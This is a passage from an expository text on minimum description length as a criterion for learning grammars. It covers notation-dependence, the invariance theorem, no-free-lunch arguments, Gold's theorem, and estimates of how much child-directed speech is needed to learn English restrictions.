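If a fair coin lands tails every time, the data are not typical of the true hypothesis. Bayes' rule with a suitable prior will still select the hypothesis that the coin is fair, but ideal MDL will select the hypothesis that it always lands tails. Vitányi and Li accept this consequence, writing that for ideal MDL "there are only data and no true hypothesis".

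Even when both conditions hold, the hypothesis that ideal MDL selects can be less probable than the Bayesian choice by a factor of up to 2^α. Vitányi and Li acknowledge that α can be as large as K(H) for a complex hypothesis. The inequality is informative for simple hypotheses, but a grammar of a natural language would take thousands of bits to describe, so the inequality permits an enormous difference in probability.

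### What remains for the grammar criterion

The criterion |G| − log p(U|G) needs neither condition, because it keeps the likelihood in its data term. It selects the MAP grammar for any sample, typical or not. Vitányi and Li prove the corresponding result for programs. With the prior 2^-K(H), Bayes' rule selects the hypothesis that minimises

K(H) − log Pr(D|H)

up to a constant, and this requires no assumption about the data. The grammar criterion is the same formula with K(H) replaced by the length of the written rules, which a learner can actually calculate. That length can exceed K(G) by any amount, as it does for the list of 1,000 sentences, but it can't fall below K(G) by more than a constant, because a short program can decode the 3-bit code.

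A more powerful notation could reduce the excess. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that some two-part codes are universal, meaning that their shortest total length for any data set is at most a constant longer than any other two-part code's. The constant doesn't depend on the data, so it matters less as the sample grows.

The case for two-part codes is also stronger for rules than for their probabilities. Grünwald and Roos report that after thirty years of work, no conceptual or mathematical reason remains to round continuous parameters and state them in a message. For discrete structures, they still find it natural to choose a prior by thinking about code lengths. A grammar has discrete rules and continuous probabilities, so a learner can state the rules in |G| bits and use a mixture or prequential code for the probabilities, as Stolcke and Omohundro in effect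 do. The prior against long grammars then applies only to the rules.

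## Whether favouring short grammars is arbitrary or false

A learner can do the MDL arithmetic correctly and still have no good reason to trust the result. Grünwald discusses two objections of this kind, which the computer scientists Geoffrey Webb and Pedro Domingos raised in the 1990s against Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler of two explanations. The objections are that the rule is arbitrary, because the length of a description depends on the notation, and that it is false, because the world need not be simple.

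### The recoded list

The charge of arbitrariness is that MDL does not specify the code for grammars. MDL picks the grammar with the smallest total description length, which includes the length of the grammar itself, |G|. That length depends on the code, and every grammar has a one-bit codeword in some valid prefix code. A learner can therefore arrive at any grammar that generates the sample by choosing a suitable code.

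The list of four sentences has already beaten the toy grammar in this way, by 9 bits to 47, once the list had the codeword 0 and every other codeword began with an extra 1. If the universal grammar, S → SS | a | b, had the codeword 0 instead, it would win with 1 + 38.2 = 39.2 bits.

The usual reply is that the learner must fix the code before hearing any data. This makes it very hard to favour the right list, because there are about ten million ways to choose four different strings of up to six a's and b's, and a code has room for at most two one-bit codewords. A designer would need no luck to favour the universal grammar in advance. But every sentence of the toy language takes at least 5.9 bits more under the universal grammar than under the toy grammar, so any two further sentences would give the toy grammar the shorter total again.

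Fixing the code in advance prevents cheating, but two honest designers can still disagree. The 3-bit code has one codeword to spare, 111. Suppose that one designer uses it for a sign + that means "one or more of the preceding symbol", and another uses it for a sign ∗ that means "zero or more". Each further repetition has probability 1/2. The learner has heard aba and abba, and wants to know whether aa is a sentence too:

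| Meaning of 111 | Grammar without aa | Total bits | Grammar with aa | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or more | S → ab+a | 21 + 3 = 24 | S → ab+a or aa | 30 + 5 = 35 |
| Zero or more | S → abb∗a | 24 + 3 = 27 | S → ab∗a | 21 + 5 = 26 |

The learner rejects aa by 11 bits with one notation and accepts it by one bit with the other. Both signs are common in computing, and neither designer has seen the data.

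### Complexity without a notation

For some statistical models, the refined codes that replace the two-part code measure a model's complexity by how many different samples it can fit well, which doesn't depend on how the model is written down.

Grünwald gives an example from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. Stevens's model relates brightness to light intensity by y = ax^b, and Fechner's by y = a ln(x + b), both with some random noise. Each has two adjustable parameters, so counting parameters can't distinguish them. But when Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated samples of four points from Fechner's model, Stevens's model fitted them better 67% of the time. Refined MDL assigns Stevens's model a higher complexity because it is more flexible, and so selects Fechner's when both fit equally well. Grünwald concludes that such comparisons are not arbitrary,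 as long as there are finitely many models and the refined code exists for each.

With infinitely many models, the learner has to favour some over others. Even a small class can be divided in several ways. Consider sequences of 0s and 1s in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Two parameters describe such a source, the probability of a 1 after a 1 and the probability of a 1 after a 0. One learner might treat a source as simple if these are equal, which means the previous symbol makes no difference. Another might treat it as simple if a 1 is as likely to repeat as a 0. Each of these special cases has one parameter. A source that repeats its last symbol 90% of the time is simple for the second learner but needs both parameters for the first. Grünwald accepts that different divisions may be equally justified and lead to different conclusions from small samples, but points out that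 every method for selecting among such models has this problem.

The refined solution doesn't remove the choice of notation for grammars, because grammars don't meet its conditions. There are infinitely many possible sets of rules, and the refined code often doesn't exist for a grammar that generates infinitely many sentences. The criterion |G| − log p(U|G) also uses a two-part code, and Grünwald warns that this version of MDL is "in danger of becoming arbitrary".

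### How far two notations can disagree

The two designers with the spare codeword eventually agree. Every sentence other than aa takes one more bit to encode under the grammar with aa, so both learners reject that grammar after four such sentences.

The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s, limits how large such disagreements can be. Suppose A and B are general-purpose programming languages, and an interpreter written in A can run programs written in B. Any program in B then also works in A if the interpreter is placed before it. So for any string, the shortest description in A is longer than the shortest in B by at most the length of the interpreter.

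An interpreter can be long compared with the evidence. When a learner compares two grammars, changing the language can shift the difference in their lengths by up to the combined length of two interpreters, one from A to B and one from B to A. If each takes 10,000 bits, the shift can be as large as 20,000 bits. In the dispute over aa, where each sentence adds one bit of evidence, the theorem would then guarantee agreement only after about 20,000 sentences.

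The difference in description length can be far larger, because the theorem sets no limit on the length of the interpreter. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) explains that if someone fixes two languages and then lets the data grow, the difference per symbol shrinks towards zero, but if the data come first, the difference between two languages chosen afterwards "can be literally anything". For example, a standard computer could be rebuilt so that the program 0 prints every sentence a particular child has heard, while a program that starts with 1 runs as before without its first bit. The rebuilt computer would still be general-purpose, but it would describe the child's whole sample in one bit, and the constant in the theorem would have to be large enough to cover the difference. With an entire library built in instead, the constant could exceed the size of anything a child hears.

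Defenders of Solomonoff's theory can answer that priors based on different computers converge as data accumulate. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, objects that this does not help real learners, because they can only approximate Solomonoff's prior and computable approximations do not always converge. Sterkenburg adds that every computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's, given a suitable choice of computer and resource limits.

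The theorem does not apply to many grammar notations. It requires that an interpreter for each language can be written in the other, and most grammar notations are too weak for that. The difference in description length between two such notations can then grow without limit.

### Formalisms that differ exponentially

Palindromes, which read the same in both directions, are a simple example. The rules S → aSa | bSb, where S can also be replaced by nothing, generate every palindrome of a's and b's with an even number of letters. A finite-state automaton, whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in, can handle palindromes only up to some maximum length n. Berwick explains in *Mind the Gap* that it needs a separate state for every possible first half, since it has to check the second half against the first. There are 2^(n/2) possible first halves, or over a million for n =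 40. The grammar needs extra symbols to enforce the same maximum, but its size grows only in proportion to n.

Berwick finds a similar gap between theories that linguists have proposed for human languages. In the question *Which violins are these sonatas difficult to play on?*, the listener interprets *these sonatas* after *play* and *which violins* after *on*, far from where the phrases appear. Generalized Phrase Structure Grammar, a formalism from around 1980, handles this with special symbols such as S/NP, which stands for a sentence with a noun phrase missing. If any of n phrases may be missing, the grammar needs symbols for all 2^n combinations. A transformational grammar, by contrast, states once that phrases can move. In 2013, Edward Stabler proved a comparable result for two more recent formalisms.

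Berwick takes exponential gaps in grammar size as a sign that the larger grammar lists cases where it should state a generalisation. This is persuasive for palindromes, but the argument about missing phrases assumes a worst case in which any number of phrases can move at once. With two phrases there are only four combinations. For an MDL learner who hears ordinary sentences, the practical difference between the formalisms may be much smaller than in the theorem's worst case.

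Neural networks can differ just as much. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, and measure size by the shortest binary encoding. They prove that for some families of languages, the smallest recurrent network (which reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed memory) is exponentially larger than a transformer for the same language, and the smallest finite-state automaton is doubly exponentially larger. The proof relies on transformers that can count up to 2^(2^N), which is over four billion for N = 5, although their size grows only polynomially with N.

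This result is surprising because transformers with fixed numerical precision can recognise fewer languages than recurrent networks can. But a notation that can describe fewer languages can still give much shorter descriptions of some of them. Under a prior of 2 to the minus size, the same language could be a reasonable guess for a learner who describes languages with transformers and practically impossible for one who uses automata.

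The description length of a network isn't well defined either until someone chooses a code for its weights. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* treats this choice as potentially arbitrary and uses the invariance theorem to try to limit its effect. It sets a transformer's weights so that the network emulates a general-purpose computer, which reads its program from special tokens in front of the input. Each such setting of the weights gets a codeword as long as the program. As the network grows, the shortest total code length approaches the best any two-part code can achieve, up to a constant.

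The constant remains, and real networks and data sets are finite. Short solutions are also hard to find. In an experiment on an algorithmic task, a solution that the researchers built by hand scored well on a description-length objective and generalised well, but standard training from random weights failed to find a similar one.

### Notation as a hypothesis about people

Some linguists accept that the result depends on the notation and conclude that the notation is something to investigate. Berwick illustrates this with an example from Chomsky about English auxiliary verbs. A tense marker comes first, and after it a speaker may add a modal such as *will*, then a form of *have*, then a form of *be*. Three optional elements give eight possible sequences. Without a sign for optional elements, the grammar needs eight rules, but with parentheses it needs one:

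Aux → Tense (Modal) (Perfective) (Progressive)

With ten optional elements, a grammar would need 1,024 rules without parentheses but only one with them. A learner who lacked the parentheses would have to justify each rule separately, using the sentences they heard.

Parentheses would not shorten the grammar if languages let speakers rotate the three elements instead of omitting them, so that Modal–Perfective–Progressive could also appear as Perfective–Progressive–Modal or Progressive–Modal–Perfective. A notation with a symbol for rotation would describe that pattern in one rule. A linguist who includes parentheses but not a rotation symbol therefore predicts that children will find optional elements easier to learn than rotation, and that prediction could be wrong.

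Katzir applies this reasoning to MDL. A theory of innate grammar already determines a code, so two theories that explain adult speech equally well may assign different lengths to the same patterns. Katzir suggests testing such theories on patterns that some languages have and others lack. For example, English speakers add a puff of air to the p in *pat* but not to the b in *bat*, and they make the vowel longer in *tab* than in *tap*. French speakers do neither. Researchers could combine each theory with an MDL learner, run both learners on realistic recordings of speech to children, and compare the order in which each learner acquires the two patterns with the order in which children do.

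On this reply, length does depend on notation, but the choice of notation is not arbitrary. The reply works only if people learn by MDL or something close to it. Katzir acknowledged in 2014 that there was very little direct evidence on whether children compare grammars this way. If a prediction fails, either the notation or the learning principle could be wrong.

A dispute in phonology shows how hard it is to separate MDL from the notation used to write grammars. In 2013, Jeffrey Heinz and William Idsardi argued that MDL was unsuitable for learning sound patterns, because the size of a pattern's automaton does not match the class of languages the pattern belongs to. Katzir replied that none of the main theories of phonology uses those automata, that grammar sizes can change with the representation, and that the argument had left out the length of the data. The reply is fair, but it also shows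 how easily someone could rescue MDL by changing the notation. Researchers can properly test MDL only if they have fixed the notation for independent reasons.

### A strategy or a belief

The charge of falsity is that MDL starts the learner with a false belief. By giving shorter grammars a higher prior, it treats them as more likely to be true. Nobody has shown that the true grammars of human languages are short, and there is good reason to doubt it, since languages are full of exceptions. Grünwald quotes Webb's version of the objection: "What good are simple models of a complex world?"

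According to Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Domingos rejects the more specific claim that, of two hypotheses with the same error on the sample, the simpler one will probably be more accurate on new data. Domingos does not object to people liking simplicity for its own sake.

Grünwald argues that the prior need not be a claim about what is true. Preferring simple models when samples are small is a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. Suppose the data follow the curve y = e^x for x between −1 and 1, plus some noise, and the learner considers only polynomials. Every hypothesis is then false, because no polynomial matches the curve exactly. But the best straight line stays within 0.28 of it, the best quadratic within 0.05 and the best cubic within 0.006. With a few noisy points, a straight line may be all that the data support,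 while a polynomial of high degree would mostly fit the noise. As the sample grows, MDL selects higher degrees and, with high probability, gets arbitrarily close to the true curve.

Rissanen went further and refused to assume that data come from any distribution. On that view, the prior can't be a belief about which distribution is true, but a learner can still look for the grammar that captures the most regularity in the sentences heard so far.

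This answers Webb better than it answers Domingos, because what makes a strategy clever or stupid is its accuracy on new data, which depends on the world. Grünwald's evidence is that if the true distribution is among the candidates, MDL methods typically converge on it at a good rate, while choosing by likelihood alone typically fails when the candidates can be arbitrarily complex. But Grünwald concedes that if none of the candidates describes the source well, both MDL and Bayesian inference can do badly at finding the best approximation. A learner with simple models in a complex world may well be in that situation.

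Solomonoff and Wallace kept the Bayesian interpretation of the prior. In Wallace's version, the prior expresses the researcher's own beliefs, and those beliefs determine the code. Someone who expects complicated grammars should therefore choose a code that gives such grammars short codewords. Webb's objection then has no force, but the method no longer favours grammars with few written rules unless the researcher believes they are more probable.

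Solomonoff's prior gives more weight to data that short programs can produce. Its supporters see this as a foundation for Occam's razor, but Sterkenburg doubts that it is one. Assigning almost any computable set of positive weights to a complete list of hypotheses yields the same family of priors, without referring to program length. The predictions are reliable in the long run because every hypothesis on the list gets some weight, and Sterkenburg does not see what a preference for simplicity adds to this explanation.

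### What counting can prove

One argument for favouring simple grammars requires no facts about languages. The priors of infinitely many grammars must sum to 1, so sufficiently long grammars must have very low priors, whatever the learner believes. At most 1,000 grammars can have a prior of 1/1000 or more, so every grammar longer than the longest of these has a lower prior. The same holds for any smaller threshold, so the prior approaches zero as grammars get longer.

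The argument leaves the rate open. Here are two priors for a list of grammars G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on:

1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …
1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, …

Suppose one prior gives the nth grammar in a list a probability of 2^-n, and another gives it 1/(n(n+1)). Both add up to 1. The terms of the second are 1 − 1/2, 1/2 − 1/3, 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, so nearly everything cancels. The thousandth grammar has a probability of 2^-1000 under the first prior, a penalty of 1,000 bits, and about one in a million under the second, a penalty of about 20 bits. A learner with the second prior could adopt the thousandth grammar on the evidence of a few sentences.

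The proof also leaves the order of the grammars open. Suppose the list runs from shortest to longest and the learner swaps the priors within each consecutive pair, so that G₂ gets 1/2, G₁ gets 1/4, G₄ gets 1/8 and G₃ gets 1/16. Wherever the two grammars in a pair differ in length, the longer one now has the higher prior. The learner could also reverse the order in blocks of a million. The proof works for every list, including one shuffled at random, so it no more supports favouring short grammars than favouring grammars near the top of the shuffled list.

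The argument proves nothing about a finite set of grammars. Katzir describes theories in which a child only sets n innate yes-or-no parameters. This gives 2^n possible grammars, all of which can have the same prior probability.

A defender could say that simple grammars are by definition those with high priors, because every prior corresponds to a code that gives these grammars short codewords. Sterkenburg points out that every prediction method favours simplicity in this sense. Under this definition, the claim that simple grammars are more probable can't be false, but it also doesn't help us choose a prior. The claim is informative, and can be false, only if we measure simplicity independently of the prior, for example by counting the symbols a grammar needs in a particular notation.

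### No free lunch

Domingos's case against simplicity draws on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with an example in which someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time, from the mornings before, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is wrong half the time, because whatever it predicts, half of the histories that are still possible go the other way.

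Averaged over all possible sequences, a learner who always chose the longest grammar would predict as well as an MDL learner, and so would one who expected every pattern to break. Domingos concludes that for every domain in which the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another in which the more complex one is.

The average gives every history equal weight, which is equivalent to assuming that oatmeal each morning depends on a fair coin flip. Past mornings then carry no information about future ones, and no code can shorten the record on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that the theorem describes a world in which learning is impossible. Wolpert answered that anyone who assumes a different distribution has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has not justified the uniform one, and they see no reason to believe that a true probability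 distribution over learning problems exists at all.

They accept a weaker conclusion, that no learning rule whose only input is data can succeed wherever some other rule would. A 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam proves this for prediction. For any learner that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence in which each symbol is one to which the learner gave a probability of 1/2 or less. A program can produce this sequence by running the learner, so the sequence follows a definite rule, but the learner never does better than guessing. Another learner with that rule built in would predict every symbol correctly. The argument covers every computable MDL learner, whatever its notation.

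Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that a learner's assumptions should be an explicit input, alongside the data. We can then prove that a method works well relative to those assumptions, without proving that they suit every problem. For the grammar criterion, the assumptions would be the set of permitted grammars and the code for writing them down. MDL would have to use that code well, and the choice of code would need separate justification, for example from what linguists know about languages.

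Sterkenburg derives a limited defence of simplicity from this position. Guarantees of accuracy on new data are stronger when the learner chooses from a set of hypotheses that can fit only a few of the possible patterns in the data, so anyone who wants such a guarantee has a reason to restrict the set as far as their knowledge of the problem allows. The defence applies to the set, not to the individual hypotheses in it. Judea Pearl observed in 1978 that the results would be the same if an arbitrary set of equal size replaced the simple hypotheses. A learner who settled in advance on a thousand long grammars would have as strong a guarantee as one who settled on a thousand short ones.

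## How much evidence a learner needs before adopting a rule

A learner's choice of grammar changes as utterances accumulate, even if the set of permitted grammars and the code are fixed. The length of a grammar, |G|, stays the same except for the bits needed to specify rule probabilities precisely, which increase slowly. The data term, −log p(U|G), grows in proportion to the sample. The preference for short grammars can therefore determine the choice at first but have almost no effect later, so a large sample can justify a longer grammar than a small one could.

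### The break-even point

Suppose that a new rule takes c bits to write down and shortens the encoding of each relevant sentence by s bits on average. After n relevant sentences, the grammar with the rule has a total that differs from the old one by

c − ns

Suppose a rule adds c bits to the grammar and saves s bits on each sentence it applies to. After n such sentences, the rule changes the total description length by c − ns bits. A learner using MDL adopts the rule once this change is negative, which happens when n is greater than c/s. In Bayesian terms, the rule starts with odds of 2^c to 1 against it, and each relevant sentence multiplies the odds in its favour by 2^s.

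When the toy grammar is compared with S → Ba, B → Bb | a, c is 3 and s is 1, so the two grammars tied after three sentences and the fourth broke the tie.

Hsu and Chater (2010), in *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, compare a longer grammar to an energy-efficient appliance, which costs more to buy but saves money with each use. Unlike a buyer, who has to guess how often the appliance will run, an MDL learner counts only the sentences it has already heard and can change its grammar after the next one. Hsu and Chater suggest that this could explain why children often apply a rule too widely at first and later retreat from it. When a learner has heard few sentences, stating the exceptions takes more bits than it saves.

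### Evidence from what nobody says

By the same arithmetic, a learner can discover without being corrected that a form is impossible, because a grammar that permits the form wastes probability on it.

Suppose that in a certain context the looser grammar gives probability 0.1 to a form that speakers never use. A stricter grammar can exclude the form and raise the probability of each of the others by a factor of 1/0.9. Every sentence with that context then takes log(1/0.9), or 0.152 bits, less. If the restriction costs 30 bits, which is ten symbols in the 3-bit code, the break-even point is 30/0.152, or about 197.4, so the learner adopts it at the 198th relevant sentence. The number depends heavily on how common the looser grammar expects the missing form to be:

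| Probability given to the missing form | Bits saved per relevant sentence | Sentences needed for a 30-bit restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 0.152 | 198 |
| 0.01 | 0.0145 | 2,070 |
| 0.001 | 0.00144 | 20,785 |

If the looser grammar were correct, the probability of the form being absent from 198 relevant sentences would be 0.9^198, or about one in a billion. That is roughly 2^-30, the factor by which the restriction's 30 bits had lowered its prior. The learner adopts the restriction once the probability of the form's absence under the looser grammar falls below this factor.

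Only sentences relevant to a rule count as evidence for it. A million sentences without the verb *donate* contain no evidence about which forms *donate* allows. A form such as *eat your plate* can also be missing for reasons unrelated to grammar, and a learner that minimizes description length may eventually adopt a rule against it anyway.

### When a list becomes the better grammar

Enough repetition can even justify the list of four sentences. If the learner hears aba, abba, abbba and abbbba r times each, the totals are

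toy grammar: 36 + 10r
list: 72 + 8r

The list takes 36 more bits to state but saves half a bit per sentence, so the two totals are equal after 72 sentences (r = 18), at 216 bits each. From the nineteenth round, the list gives the shorter total.

Only a small part of that half bit is evidence about which sentences are possible. The toy grammar assigns 1/16 of its probability to sentences with five or more b's, which never occur. Excluding them would shorten the encoding by log(16/15), or 0.09 bits per sentence. The other 0.41 bits come from the frequencies, because the toy grammar makes aba eight times as probable as abbbba, but the learner hears them equally often. A grammar that stopped at four b's but kept the toy grammar's proportions, and was also 36 bits longer, would need 387 sentences instead of 73 to give a shorter total description than the toy grammar.

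A learner who hears real output of the toy grammar will not end up with the list, because about one sentence in sixteen has five or more b's, and a single such sentence rules out the list.

### Gold's theorem

Learning from absence seems to conflict with E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem that no learner can identify the context-free languages from positive examples alone. (A context-free language is one that a grammar can generate using only rules that replace a single placeholder, as all the grammars above do.) Many authors have concluded from this theorem that children must be born with knowledge that narrows down the possible languages.

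Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out Gold's assumptions. A language is a set of sentences, without probabilities. The learner hears an endless sequence of sentences from the language. Every sentence in the language appears at least once, in any order and with any repetitions. After each sentence, the learner guesses a language. To succeed, the learner must eventually guess correctly and never change that guess. It must do this for every language in the class and for every permitted sequence.

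The toy language is enough to show why this is impossible. Let L₁ contain only aba, let L₂ contain aba and abba, and so on, with one more b allowed each time. The toy language contains all the sentences of all these finite languages. A speaker can defeat any learner as follows:

1. The speaker repeats aba until the learner guesses L₁. If that never happens, the learner has failed on L₁.
2. The speaker adds abba and alternates between the two sentences until the learner guesses L₂, then adds abbba, and so on.
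3. If the learner follows every time, the speaker eventually uses every sentence of the toy language, but the learner has changed its guess infinitely often and never settled on that language.
4. If the learner stops following, perhaps because it has guessed the toy language, the speaker adds no more sentences. The learner has then failed on a finite language.

No learner can handle all these languages, and they are all context-free, so no learner can handle the whole class of context-free languages. According to *Language generation in the limit* (2024), Dana Angluin fully characterised when learners can succeed in this model in 1980. Her condition is that each language has a finite set of telltale sentences that do not all belong to any smaller language inside it. The toy language has no such set, because any finite selection of its sentences also belongs to some Lₙ.

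Johnson corrects several popular accounts of Gold's theorem. The difficulty does not come from the complexity of any one language, since a learner can trivially learn a single language by always guessing it. An infinite class is also trivial to learn if no two of its languages share a sentence. The theorem covers every possible learner, not just naive ones, including those who prefer simple hypotheses and those who treat a missing sentence as evidence. An MDL learner therefore does not refute the theorem, and the speaker described above would make it fail too.

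### Why random samples make a difference

Gold's impossibility result doesn't apply to a probabilistic learner, which faces an easier problem. Gold's speaker can choose each sentence to mislead the learner. If the sentences instead come independently from a fixed distribution, no speaker can withhold abba until the learner has adopted L₁.

Suppose the learner is deciding between the toy grammar and L₄, a list of the four sentences with up to four b's. If the source is the toy grammar, the probability that n sentences in a row have at most four b's is (15/16)^n, which is about 2^-36 when n is 387. If the source is L₄, the toy grammar needs half a bit more per sentence than the list does. Whichever one the learner guesses first, the evidence will almost certainly lead it to the right one. Success now means being right with probability 1, so sequences that mislead the learner forever are possible,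 but their total probability is zero. Horning proved in 1969 that this kind of learning is possible for stochastic grammars under suitable assumptions.

Johnson argues that Gold's standard does not match what children do either. It requires success in every environment but allows any finite amount of time. Children need to succeed only in normal surroundings, and may end up with a language slightly different from their parents', but they have only a few years and, by an estimate Johnson cites, 4.28 million sentences. Adding any fixed deadline to Gold's requirements would make even two overlapping languages unlearnable, because the speaker could use only shared sentences until the deadline had passed. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that is not a problem for people who make calculators.

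Chater (2004), in *What can be learned from positive data*, objects more broadly that if positive examples could never correct an overly permissive hypothesis, the problem would affect all learning from experience, not just language. Astronomers, for instance, see only what planets do and have no list of orbits that planets cannot follow.

### A limit on the total error

These arguments show that a learner will recover from its mistakes, but not how soon. In *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, Chater and Vitányi (2006) use a 1978 theorem of Solomonoff's to bound the total error of an ideal learner that averages over all programs. Let μ be the distribution over texts produced by the computable process behind the language, which may involve chance, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program for μ.

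One of the programs in the average is the correct one, with weight 2^-K(μ), so the learner gives any text at least 2^-K(μ) times its true probability. To encode the text, the learner therefore needs at most K(μ) bits more than someone who already knew the language. This limit holds however long the text is, because K(μ), like |G|, is added only once.

The rest of the proof turns this into a statement about predictions. The text is a string of 0s and 1s, and the learner predicts each bit from those before it. The expected extra code length for the whole text is the sum of the expected extra lengths for each bit. For a single bit, the squared difference between the learner's probability and the true one is at most (ln 2)/2 times the extra length. So the expected squared errors, added up over an endless text, come to at most

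(ln 2)/2 × K(μ)

or about 0.35 K(μ). If the process took 100,000 bits to describe, the sum could not exceed about 34,700. The expected squared error could then be 0.01 or more, which corresponds to being off by about 0.1, for at most 3.5 million bits of text. That is less than half a megabyte at eight bits per character.

Those 3.5 million bits need not come first, however. A learner could be wrong about a rare construction for years while adding very little to the sum. Chater and Vitányi stress that their result does not show that children can learn a language this way, because it allows unlimited data and a learner that no computer can fully implement. They also extend the result from prediction to grammaticality judgements, assuming error-free input. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011) show that, for a wide class of languages, a learner can use a sample of sentences to recover the exact process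 that produced them.

### How long some English rules would take

Hsu and Chater used the break-even formula to estimate how much English a child would have to hear to learn each of 19 restrictions. Searching through all possible grammars of English is infeasible, so for each restriction they compared just two, one with the restriction and one without. The rest of the grammar is the same in both, so they didn't need to write it out. They only had to assume its size, because each symbol takes more bits to encode in a larger grammar. They tried 200 and 100,000 symbols, and the larger figure nearly doubled the number of bits needed to encode the rules.

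English speakers say both *I gave some money to the museum* and *I gave the museum some money*, but only the first pattern works with *donate*. The looser grammar puts both verbs in one class, which uses the pattern with *to* with probability 0.2. Indicating the pattern then takes 2.3 bits for each correct use of *donate*, while the stricter grammar needs none. Separating the verbs also makes the probabilities for *give* more accurate, and the total saving is 4.9 bits per use of *donate* in the spoken part of the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts and conversations. The restriction adds 44.9 or 89.7 bits to the grammar, depending on the grammar's size, so about 9 or 18 uses are enough to justify it. Hsu and Chater assume that a child hears six million words a year, including about seven uses of *donate*, so the child would need between 1.3 and 2.5 years.

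Here are some of their estimates from the whole British corpus, with the larger grammar:

| What English does not allow | Bits for the rule | Bits saved per occurrence | Occurrences needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jimmy is shorter than she's* | 201.6 | 0.9 | 237 | 0.2 |
| *I fell the ball* | 89.7 | 0.5 | 181 | 2.1 |
| *I donated the museum some money* | 89.7 | 2.6 | 34 | 2.2 |
| *I'm gonna the store* | 201.6 | 0.5 | 432 | 11.7 |
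| *I created her a sculpture* | 89.7 | 0.2 | 373 | 54.1 |
| *Who do you think that called mom?* | 416.7 | 0.05 | 7,900 | 757 |
| *Which team do you wanna win?* | 283 | 0.13 | 2,263 | 9,427 |

The restriction on *that* is hard to learn partly because speakers omit the word about 95% of the time even where it is allowed. Its absence from the forbidden position is therefore weak evidence for a rule, since ruling out a form with a probability of 0.05 saves only 0.07 bits per sentence. The restriction on *wanna* is hard to learn mainly because the relevant kind of question is extremely rare.

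The choice of corpus can greatly change the estimates. A child would need about seven months to learn the restriction on *gonna* from input resembling the recordings of adults talking to children, but nearly 60 years from input resembling a large corpus of American English. The American corpus contains fewer relevant examples, and each one saves fewer bits because *gonna* is much rarer there relative to *going to*. The estimates of centuries for *that* and *wanna* come only from the general corpora, because the recordings of speech to children had too few examples.

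Hsu and Chater also compared their estimates with children's judgements. In a 2004 experiment by Anna Theakston, eight-year-olds said whether they accepted incorrect uses of various verbs. For the eight verbs that Hsu and Chater had analysed, acceptance rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the estimated learning time, except for *pour*. Verb frequency predicted the answers less well, with *fall* as a further exception. The results of a second experiment, with three of the verbs, also matched the predicted order. These findings are encouraging, but they cover too few verbs to show that children choose rules by comparing description lengths.

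Hsu and Chater call their results a limit on what an ideal learner could achieve under particular assumptions. Their learner can already tell nouns from verbs and has the right restriction among its candidates, which makes its task easier, but it learns each verb separately, which slows its learning. *Variability, negative evidence, and the acquisition of verb argument constructions* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott, 2010) models a learner that also generalises about verbs as a group, so it can use what it knows about other verbs to interpret a few examples of a new one.

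### Which type of grammar a corpus supports

The sentences a child hears can also provide evidence about what kind of grammar to look for. The standard example is the English question. *The boy who is smiling is happy* becomes *Is the boy who is smiling happy?*, with the second *is* moved to the front. A child who had heard only simpler questions might move the first *is* instead. Chomsky argued that people may never hear the examples that would show which *is* to move. On this view, children must know in advance that rules depend on how phrases are nested rather than on word order.

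In *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2010) tested whether a learner could infer this from ordinary speech. They took 21,671 sentences that adults had said to a child named Adam and replaced each word with its category, such as noun or verb, which left 2,336 different sentence types. They then compared four kinds of grammar. One listed all the sentence types, and another allowed any sequence of categories. The other two were regular grammars, which build sentences in one direction only, and context-free grammars, which can nest phrases freely. The prior favoured grammars that take fewer and less specific choices to write down, so its negative logarithm serves as |G|.

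The researchers repeated the comparison on six samples, the smallest of which contained only the most frequent sentence types. Converted to bits, the totals for some of the samples were:

| Sentence types | List | Any sequence | Best regular grammar | Best context-free grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 167 | 188 | 199 | 263 |
| 37 | 1,102 | 687 | 827 | 795 |
| 268 | 10,585 | 4,816 | 4,172 | 3,939 |
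| 2,336 | 123,682 | 58,234 | 40,077 | 39,931 |

With eight very short sentence types, the list has the shortest total. With 37, the grammar that allows any sequence does, and with 268 or more, a context-free grammar does. These context-free grammars also form the question about the smiling boy correctly, while the best regular grammars do not. The corpus contains no direct evidence for that question, but its other sentences provide indirect evidence by using the same kinds of phrases in many positions.

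The break-even formula explains only part of this. On the full corpus, the best context-free grammar is 1,890 bits longer than the grammar that allows any sequence, but it encodes the sentences in about 20,200 fewer bits. Compared with the best regular grammar, it encodes the sentences in 599 more bits but is itself 744 bits shorter. The researchers considered only grammars that could generate every sentence in the sample, so the grammars had to grow with the corpus. Regular grammars grew faster because they need separate rules for the same phrase in different positions.

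A difference of 146 bits makes the context-free grammar about 10^43 times as probable, but that difference is less than half a percent of the total, so a better regular grammar could reverse the result. The researchers had designed these grammars by hand, so they also searched for improvements by computer. This search widened the gap to 449 bits, and a separate automatic search for regular grammars found none that came close on the full corpus.

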